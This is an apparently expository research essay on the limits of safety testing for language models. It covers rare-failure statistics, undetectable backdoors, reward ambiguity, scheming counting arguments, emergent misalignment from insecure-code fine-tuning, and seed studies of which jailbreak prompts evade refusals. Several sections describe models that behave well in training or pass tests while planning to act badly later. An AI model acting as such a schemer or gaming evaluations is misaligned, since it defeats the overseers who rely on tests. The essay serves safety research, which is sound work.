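The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass a suite of that size about four times out of five.

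These figures assume independent tests, but developers often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail those prompts together. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 tests carry roughly as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The bound then rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

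A test can also miss a failure on a prompt it includes, because a language model samples its answers at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

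### Contexts the tests leave out

The calculation changes if the tests and real use have different distributions. Suppose that model C fails only on harmful requests inside project files, and that these make up a share $q$ of the tests. The model then passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-q)^n$, which equals 1 when $q = 0$, however large $n$ is. If the same requests make up 5% of real use, the model fails 5% of the time in real use, even after passing a million such tests.

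Kaur states that a clean result on one distribution puts no upper limit on failures under another unless some assumption connects the two. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries mostly cover ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write.

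Testers need many tests to encounter a context that is rare among the test inputs. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that if a context makes up 1 in 1,000 test inputs, a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Srivastava also finds that choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where a random-looking rule scatters the dangerous inputs and earlier answers give no clue to where they are. In that case, if 1 input in 100,000 is dangerous, 10,000 well-chosen queries have at most a 10% chance of hitting one.

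Natural contexts are unlikely to be so well hidden. A tester who thinks of coding agents can try project files first and expose model C in a few queries. The worst case is more relevant when someone has deliberately hidden a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no one can feasibly detect. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this kind of secrecy is impossible when the attacker's rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used could learn the rule by repeating the training, but obtaining examples of the trigger may be the hardest part.

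### Different goals, same behavior

A similar ambiguity arises when researchers try to infer what a system is optimizing. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a score to taking an action in one situation and ending up in another. Reward learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior or human preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) showed that several functions often fit equally well, even with infinite data.

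Different reward functions can produce the same behavior. A trivial example is doubling every reward, which leaves the best action unchanged. Cases involving chance are more troubling. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 points for either outcome, while another gives 10 points for X and subtracts 2 for Y. Both average 4 points, so if the only alternative is a safe option worth 2 points under either function, an agent maximizing either one will take the action.

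Then the environment changes so that the action leads to Y 90% of the time. The first function still gives an average of 4 points, but the second now gives $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$. An agent maximizing the first function takes the action, while an agent maximizing the second chooses the safe option, a difference that no amount of testing in the original environment could have revealed.

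Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger version. For any reward function and any set of average rewards chosen for the new environment, some other function matches the original in the old environment and produces the chosen averages wherever the consequences of actions have changed. Data that reveal only average rewards therefore do not constrain which actions the learned function rewards most there. The result requires that rewards can vary with the outcome, as in the example.

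The ambiguity is harmless if every function that fits the data recommends the same actions in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources of data meet this condition when the environment is fixed and the aim is to find the best actions. They also proved that unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behavior, with a known pattern of human error, determine the reward for every transition that can actually occur. This setting is closer to RLHF, but real comparisons are limited in number and people's errors do not follow a known formula.

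### Existence and selection

These results show that unsafe equivalents exist, but not that safety fine-tuning tends to find them. Santos-Grueiro assumed a pair of hypotheses that agree on the tests, and built the Llama model by rewarding the switch. Skalse and colleagues constructed a reward function to fit the chosen averages. By the same reasoning, no finite number of sums can prove that a pocket calculator adds correctly, since it might add one untested pair of numbers incorrectly. People trust calculators anyway because they know how engineers build them.

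Bayes' rule makes the distinction precise. After a model passes the tests, the odds that it is model A rather than model C are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{pass})}{P(C \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid C)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(C)}.$$

If the tests contain no project files, both models are equally likely to pass and the first factor is 1. Testing therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and they depend on how often the training procedure returns each model, which the theorem doesn't determine. If the procedure returns model A 1,000 times as often as model C, the developer has good reason for confidence despite the theorem. If it returns them equally often, the odds are still even after a perfect score.

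The same formula shows why testing is still useful. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 independent tests from the same distribution, so a clean result nearly rules it out. Reworded requests eliminate model B. Testing in each new context eliminates more models, and those that remain may be mostly safe. Santos-Grueiro accepts that testing is indispensable and objects only to treating a pass as proof of good behavior everywhere. Kaur finds that when failures are fairly common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds of a 1% failure rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, about 14-fold.

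### Assumptions that would allow stronger conclusions

One possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs produce similar failure rates. Testing one input would then also provide evidence about similar inputs. But it is hard to define similarity in a way that matches how the model works. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A request inside a project file may also be close in meaning to the plain request but far from it in how the model processes it.

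Smoothness can also apply to the distribution of risk across requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce harmful content, even if the model's sampled answers were all safe. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest requests and extended it to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. This method goes well beyond the 3-in-$n$ bound, which uses only the count of failures. But it assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that the most dangerous ones continue the same trend. The forecast would fail for Model C, whose risk is near zero on every test request but jumps in a context that the tests omit.

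Simplicity is another possible reason to expect model A rather than model C. If model C needs everything model A needs plus an exception for project files, a training procedure that favors simple solutions should produce model A more often. This would shift the prior odds in Bayes' rule toward model A, which the tests cannot do. To rely on this argument, a developer would need a measure of simplicity by which safe models are simpler, and evidence that training favors solutions that are simple by that measure.

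Access to a model's internals would relax the theorem's first assumption, since the tester would observe more than conversations. Santos-Grueiro notes that such a tester might be able to distinguish two models that give the same answers through different internal computations. Even full access does not make verification easy in general. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify every highly expressive system infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such worst-case results do not mean that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

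Access to a model's internals already lets researchers make some measurements with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues pushed a model's internal activity toward harmful answers, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was than the altered one to give it. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. This method measures the risk on a known prompt but does not identify which prompts to try.

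Srivastava analyzes a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to detect whether it has entered its dangerous context. If the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the model is in that context, Srivastava's formula requires about 62,000 inputs from real use, and as many from the tests, to guarantee an estimate of the real failure rate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A tester who had inputs from real use could get the same guarantee by running the model on about 740 of them and counting the failures. A probe would be more useful before any such inputs are available, but the tester would then need a reason to trust it in contexts where nobody has checked it.

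## Theories of which solution training selects

If no test covers the context where models A and C differ, the odds that a trained model is A rather than C depend on how often training produces each one. Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, but researchers have several theories about it. Most of them combine how well a solution fits the training data with a prior preference among solutions, which determines the outcome when solutions fit equally well. The theories differ mainly in how they explain where that preference comes from.

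### Simplicity

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, gives a precise meaning to the idea that learning favors simple solutions. It describes Bayesian inference rather than ordinary training. One starts with a prior probability for every setting of a network's weights, updates on the data, and sees how much probability ends up in each region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to compare the regions around two different solutions. Leaving out smaller terms, the region around solution $w$ has the score

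$$F_n(w) \approx n\,L(w) + \lambda(w)\log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Physicists call this kind of quantity a free energy. It is minus the logarithm of the region's probability, up to a constant that both regions share, so inference prefers the lower score.

The complexity $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, reflects how precisely the weights have to be set. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. With $n$ examples, one can detect an excess loss of about $1/n$, so the volume of settings that can't be distinguished from the best is roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this volume is about $\lambda \log n$. A simple solution, with a small $\lambda$, sits in a broad basin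 where many nearby settings work almost as well.

Suppose the simpler of two solutions has a loss 0.001 higher than the other's and a $\lambda$ 10 lower. The log odds in its favor are $10 \ln n - 0.001\,n$, which stays positive until about $n = 117{,}000$. The table compares this case with one where the losses are equal. Positive numbers favor the simpler solution.

| Training examples | Log-odds, loss 0.001 higher | Log-odds, equal losses |
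|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 82 | 92 |
| 117,000 | about 0 | 117 |
| 1,000,000 | −862 | 138 |

A loss gap of 0.001 could come from a rare kind of example. If the two solutions have the same loss except on one example in 10,000, where the simpler solution's loss is 10 higher, the average gap is 0.001. A dataset of 117,000 examples would contain about a dozen of these, which in this case is enough to cancel the advantage of being simpler. Some real fine-tuning sets are smaller than 117,000 examples and others are larger.

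The last column shows underspecification. No example counts against the simpler solution, so inference favors it at every $n$, and more strongly with more data of the same kind. This would favor model A over model C, but perhaps also model B over model A. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about the other column, where a finite dataset could yield a simpler approximation of aligned behavior even if the data single out aligned behavior as the best solution. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone, which gives up some accuracy for simplicity, could make this worse.

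However, actual training does not sample from a Bayesian posterior. It takes many small steps from one starting point, and the weights it finds need not be in the most probable region. The evidence Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer for a connection between training and the posterior is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025). It studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, as they learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated $\lambda$, then settled on a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. A Bayesian posterior would also shift from the general solution to the memorizing one as $n$ grew. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one small task.

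Evidence also suggests that the formula does not apply literally to fine-tuning. Log-odds of 69 mean odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1, so if differences in complexity were typically this large, every run should reach the same solution. Yet McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models differed widely on subject-object swaps. Either the competing solutions had nearly equal scores, or the scores did not determine which one training reached. A fine-tuning run also starts from pretrained weights and may stay close to them, so it could reach a nearby solution instead of a broader one farther away.

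### Counting arguments

Another line of reasoning starts from how many solutions would pass. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer is a version of model C whose exception is a real opportunity to gain power.

The argument is that a model that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal would give it a reason to behave well until training ends. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, so other things being equal, one should expect a schemer. Carlsmith prefers to argue more loosely that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless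 something about training rules it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25%, which he describes as a gut estimate.

Scheming also requires the model to understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the current episode, and seek high reward now because it expects this to bring power later. Carlsmith notes that training penalizes long-term goals whenever they lead the model to sacrifice reward. Training may also be unable to turn an ordinary model into a schemer through tiny changes that each improve the reward.

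Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ different functions fit all the examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers on other pairs. Yet networks trained this way do generalize to new problems.

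Ordinary training can find a good solution even when many bad ones are nearby. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to fit their training data but fail on new data. These networks got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing gives 50%. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% right.

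Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favor any. The results of this rule depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of unsafe models depends on whether one counts goals, functions or weight settings.

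In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, critics including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody should count settings of the weights rather than functions, because training produces weights and many settings can implement the same function. Memorizing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits. Suppose that a program for addition takes 2,000. In a network with $N$ bits of storage, roughly $2^{N-14{,}000}$ settings contain the memorized table, whatever the values of the remaining bits, and $2^{N-2{,}000}$ contain the program, which is $2^{12{,}000}$ times as many. Counted this way, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize, but it becomes an argument about simplicity, because a solution that uses fewer bits leaves more of them free, just as a low $\lambda$ leaves more room in weight space.

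A hypothetical case shows how the number of possible solutions and their simplicity together affect which one safety fine-tuning selects. Suppose the data lack 100 contexts, and a model could have exceptions to safe behavior in any combination of them. Only one of the $2^{100}$ possible models is safe everywhere. If each exception takes $b$ extra bits to specify and makes a model $2^b$ times less likely, the safe model's share of the total probability is $1/(1+2^{-b})^{100}$.

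| Extra bits per exception | Probability of the model with no exceptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in $10^{30}$ |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 91% |

The top row is a pure count of functions, and the success of neural networks shows that such a count does not predict which solution training selects. But even a preference for simplicity may not prevent exceptions if there are many of them and each adds little complexity. The dispute therefore depends on how much complexity an exception adds in a pretrained network, which the counting argument does not establish.

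Defenders of the argument say that a schemer does not need a list of exceptions. Following a single rule, such as "serve this long-term goal", would make it behave well in training and badly once it had an opportunity, and the goal could have a very short description. Belrose and Pope reply that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, since the evidence for the bias they cite comes from research on networks in general and not on models capable of planning.

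One commenter on the essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fit those levels. The result favors explanations based on simplicity over those based on counting solutions, but it is not wholly reassuring, because the rule training picked before the fix was simple and wrong.

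### Selection by behavior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. In this model, a network contains many computations that influence its actions, and training strengthens those that lead to rewarded behavior. If picking up trash earns a reward, training strengthens whatever circuit makes the network pick up trash. Mallen and Shlegeris call a computation a motivation if it favors actions expected to bring about some outcome. They use the word for a pattern in the network's behavior, which need not involve feelings or a coherent long-term goal.

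Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. A motivation to write correct code does not earn the highest possible reward, because some of the tests may be wrong and the agent could earn more by passing those too. In the simplest version of the model, three kinds of motivation tie for the highest reward:

- pursuing reward itself, or something closely linked to it, such as being the version that the developer deploys
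- scheming for a long-term goal
- a "kludge", or patchwork, of narrower motivations that together produce the rewarded behavior

When the reward is flawed, the motivation that the developer intended is not on this list, which is a structural failure. When the reward is accurate on every training input, the intended motivation ties with the others. Mallen and Shlegeris attribute the choice among them to what they call implicit priors, which favor different motivations. Simplicity may favor one general motivation over a patchwork of narrower ones. A counting argument favors schemers over reward-seekers. Speed favors a patchwork, because a habit that fits the situation requires less computation than reasoning about distant goals. Pretraining also matters, because a model that never tries a certain way of cheating during training is never rewarded for it.

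The model makes one useful prediction about patchworks like model C, which is that more varied training should produce fewer local exceptions. Whenever training introduces a situation that no existing habit covers, it strengthens motivations general enough to handle it. However, the general motivation may not be the intended one, and developers may use so few kinds of reward that a patchwork covers them all.

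Testing before release is also part of the selection. A developer could offer a model high reward for doing something plainly harmful and discard the model if it accepts. This would catch a model that pursues reward whatever the consequences, but a competent schemer would decline. Repeated testing and retraining could thus favor models that are good at passing tests. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that the behavioral selection model may be of little use if each step of training depends heavily on what the AI learned earlier. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the approach leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations.

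### Selection among characters

The persona selection model gives the fullest account of the prior. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, describe it in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A network that predicts human writing has to predict what people and fictional characters will say, so during pretraining it learns to simulate many different personas. On this theory, later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

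Their formal statement of the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Pretraining supplies a probability for each persona $h$. Training on response $y_i$ to input $x_i$ then raises the probability of personas that would have given that response:

$$P(h \mid \text{data}) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h).$$

A conscientious character would refuse to explain how to poison a neighbor's dog, even if the request appeared inside a project file. Human writing contains many conscientious people but hardly any who make an exception for project files. The theory therefore implies that training is more likely to produce model A than model C, although both fit the data. But human writing is also full of hypocrites, double agents and employees who behave well only when the boss is watching. Many of them would have refused every request in the training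 set, so the theory gives less reason to expect that training will avoid exceptions like theirs.

A response can also suggest traits that the developer didn't mean to train. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its hidden instructions secret. Training it to say that it has no such instructions would be evidence that the Assistant is a liar, and Marks and colleagues predict that it would then be dishonest in other situations too. They recommend training it to say that it cannot share the instructions.

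They argue for the theory partly on grounds of simplicity. A pretrained network can already simulate characters with all sorts of goals, and adapting this ability should take less change than building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for arms, wings and flippers. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data and found that the resulting assistants shifted in the same direction.

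Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant character explains all of a model's behavior. Certain strings of gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why they would persuade a character. Marks and colleagues attribute the effect to the strings disrupting the simulation itself. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model predicted the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the pretrained model predicted both results about equally, so post-training had changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

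They also say training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim. Such a mechanism could produce something like model C from characters who are each recognizable. Reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behavior without any characters, as in programs that taught themselves chess, so the theory may become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues report that this did not seem to happen during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially.

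### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known test of these ideas. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none.

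The training data contained no such questions. A model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged would fit them well, and so would a model that is malicious in general. Training moved at least partway toward the second. (The extent varies with the random seed and sometimes depends on cues in the prompt, and the same tendency to spread can also work in favor of good behavior.)

Counting functions predicts this result poorly, because most functions that fit the code examples would answer other questions with nonsense, but the model's answers were coherent and recognizably villainous. The behavioral selection model makes no definite prediction, since both solutions produce the same behavior in training. The persona model predicts the direction of the change, because someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely than most people to be malicious.

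The Bayesian account predicts the size of the change less well. Suppose that a malicious character starts out 1,000 times less likely than a careful one, but is five times as likely to write each piece of insecure code. Ten examples would make the malicious character almost 10,000 times as likely as the careful one, and 6,000 would leave practically no doubt between the two. But most of the model's answers were still normal. Other characters, such as a sarcastic or careless programmer, could explain some of this. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning purely as Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong.

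Researchers have also kept the insecure code the same but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for it. Training on these examples no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The persona model explains this easily, since writing insecure code on request is following instructions. The other theories can also explain it. A model that already follows instructions needs little change to fit the new data, so a preference for simple changes would leave its character unchanged. Mallen and Shlegeris would say that the new prompts allow the intended motivation to earn full reward.

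Two other results favor the persona model more specifically. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. A general preference for simplicity predicts this only with the added assumption that the network already represents a speaker from that period. Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found a pattern of activity in misaligned versions of GPT-4o that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining data.

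### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suspected that the training method was the reason models changed their whole character instead of just learning one bad habit. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their open models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank limits how complex the change can be. Cundy reasoned that if the additional weights had too little capacity to learn a new skill, training would amplify a character that the network already had. Misalignment should then peak at intermediate ranks, because very low ranks should change almost nothing and very high ranks should leave enough capacity to learn insecure coding by itself.

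Cundy repeated the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds at each. Average misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50 and then fell, but only about 2% of answers were misaligned overall, and two questions produced most of the effect. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, so limited capacity cannot be the only cause. The result weakly supports the idea that training selects broad changes because they require less capacity.

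*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) compares the two solutions more directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice in one subject produced a broadly misaligned model. Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects produced a model that gave bad advice only in the trained subject. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but it needed the penalty to do so. The broad solution achieved a lower loss, was more robust to perturbation, and had more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

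A low $\lambda$ roughly means that a solution holds up under perturbation, so the broad solution's robustness supports the simplicity account. Its influence on pretraining text fits the persona model's claim that it reuses something the network learned from human writing. The broad solution also had lower loss, so the two were not exactly tied, and better fit may explain part of the preference for it.

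The simplicity and persona accounts are hard to separate here because they make the same prediction whenever the smallest change to the network produces a familiar character. Their predictions would differ if the smallest change, such as a refusal rule tied to one file format, matched no recognizable character. To explain why training would select model A over model C, the persona account relies on characters with model C's exception being rare in human writing, while the simplicity account relies on the exception being hard to represent. If a pretrained network can represent the exception easily, only the persona account still gives a reason to expect model A.

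## Retraining experiments with different random seeds

Theories of inductive bias disagree about why training prefers some solutions, but researchers can check how consistent the preference is by repeating the training with new random seeds. A chat model has separate seeds for pretraining and later training, so varying both can also show at which stage the differences arise.

### Reward models that agreed on familiar answers

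In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues applied D'Amour and colleagues' idea of underspecification to reward models, which score answers during RLHF. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models per task at each size. Within each set of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 69.2% accuracy at predicting which of two assistant answers people preferred, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

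The reward models agreed much less when each had to pick the best of 16 new answers. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same answer 55% of the time, compared with 44% for two models from different runs and 6% for random picking. This is a strict test, because a tiny change in score can swap the ranking of two good answers. Still, the pretraining seed clearly added disagreement beyond what the fine-tuning seed caused. Agreement fell further after the researchers trained a language model on one reward model's scores, since that training favors answers that this reward model overrates.

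Averaging the scores of five reward models helped, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs, but it could not correct errors that all five shared. In the human preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of answers were lists. After RLHF with the averaged scores, about half were lists. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the shared behavior is intended.

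### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether safety training produces the same model each time. They started from the 1-billion-parameter models in DataDecide, a public collection of base models of several sizes. The collection covers 25 data recipes, which are pretraining datasets that differ in source, filtering and deduplication. At this size, each recipe has three pretraining runs of 100 billion tokens that differ only in their random seed.

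The researchers gave all 75 base models the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The supervised stage used about 866,000 examples, including the safety data, and the DPO stage used about 378,000 preference pairs. Each of the 150 resulting models then answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, for almost 10 million answers. The prompts came from public benchmarks, and each disguised a harmful request. The researchers had removed prompts that overlapped with the training data.

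The WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals, so a model that refuses in 15 of 20 coherent answers has a rate of 0.25. To compare two models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation $r$ between the models' rates across all prompts. The correlation is close to 1 if the prompts that one model refuses least often are also those that the other refuses least often.

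If the true rate is 0.5, an estimate from 20 answers will typically be off by about 0.11, and this noise lowers the correlation. The researchers used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two models' measured rates. To find a model's reliability, one splits its answers into two sets of ten, calculates the rates from each set, and correlates them. If this correlation is $h$, the reliability for all 20 answers is $2h/(1+h)$. In one group of twelve models, reliabilities were about 0.945. An observed correlation of 0.930 then becomes $0.930/0.945 \approx 0.98$, and one of 0.767 becomes about 0.81.

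Chang and colleagues checked the correction by repeating the post-training of those twelve models with the same base models and order of examples, changing only how they divided the work among processors. The corrected correlation between each original and its repeat averaged 0.9999, which supports the correction.

### Which prompts get past a model

The main result is in the second column of the table. The remaining columns describe the same pattern in other ways.

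| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably get past one model and also the other | Attack rankings that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A prompt counts as reliable if it gets past the model at least nine times in ten. Prompts near this cutoff can fall on either side by chance, which probably explains part of the 25% that fail to carry over even between models with the same base. The last column gives the share of attack-method pairs whose order reverses on the second model, counting only pairs where one method succeeds 10 to 20 percentage points more often than the other on the first.

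The three correlations fell in the same order for each of the 25 recipes. Starting from a different pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The pattern of failures was distinctive enough to identify models from the same pretraining run. Given the failure rates of a model with one post-training seed, the researchers picked out the other model from that run among 75 candidates every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time.

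Unrelated models agree partly because some attacks work well against every model and some requests are easy for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues estimated these general effects on 1,212 prompts that combine known attacks with known requests. After they subtracted the effects, the difference in correlation between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only its data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Separate runs on the same data therefore agree mostly on which attacks are generally strong and which requests are generally easy to refuse, and much less on which particular combinations succeed.

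### How often a model fails

A correlation does not reflect the overall level of failure. If one model failed exactly twice as often as another on every prompt, their correlation would still be 1. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared the models' average non-refusal rates. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these averages, the base model within its recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the data recipe and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed.

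So the pretraining data substantially affect how often a model fails but hardly affect which prompts it fails on. Among models with the same data recipe, the post-training seed accounts for $19/(32+19)$, or about 37%, of the variance in the overall failure rate. A researcher who ranked two recipes using one model from each would get a different order from the one given by the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

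WildGuard often mistook refusals for non-refusals, so it overestimated the failure rates. Its average non-refusal rate was 0.528, which fell to 0.278 after the researchers corrected it using human labels. These errors could also have inflated the main result, since two models with the same base write similar answers and WildGuard might mislabel both. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The correlation was still higher between models with the same base than between models with different bases. The difference was 0.156, compared with 0.203 under WildGuard's labels, but with so few answers the 95% interval is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

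### The same seed gives a different model

Reusing the pretraining seed only partly reproduced a model's weak points in a test by Chang and colleagues, who pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same initial weights and data order. After post-training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models that shared a single run. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985.

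Runs with the same seed diverge because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes how the sums are rounded. In a short test, the weights of two such runs differed by a few parts per million after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full run, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds. The researchers also trained models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run, but neither kind of sharing made the models' failures detectably more alike.

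Tiny disturbances thus grew during pretraining until they changed which attacks succeed. They did not do so in post-training, where the repeats had a correlation of 0.9999. A developer can therefore reproduce a model's weak points almost exactly from the base model, but not from the seed and data alone.

### How far the result reaches

Repeating this safety training on one of these base models gives nearly the same result each time. That counts against the simplest version of the view that fine-tuning picks arbitrarily among equally good solutions. Chance differences between pretraining runs, which no developer chose, determine most of the variation in which prompts succeed before post-training begins. The selection is therefore still arbitrary with respect to safety, but it happens earlier than that view assumes.

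A consistent outcome can also be bad. Even after correction, the models failed to refuse these prompts more than a quarter of the time, and models from the same base tended to fail on the same ones. Theories that appeal only to the training data, such as how common a kind of character is in human writing, might explain what all the runs have in common, but not why two runs on the same data fail on different prompts.

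The result looks very different from McCoy and colleagues' experiment, in which 100 fine-tuning runs from one BERT model scored between 0% and 66% on the same stress test. One possible reason is that each of those runs began with new random weights in the final layer, while Chang and colleagues' post-training adds no new weights. The tasks differ too. Many of the stress-test questions had a single shortcut that a model either relied on or did not, so a small change inside the model could have changed many answers at once.

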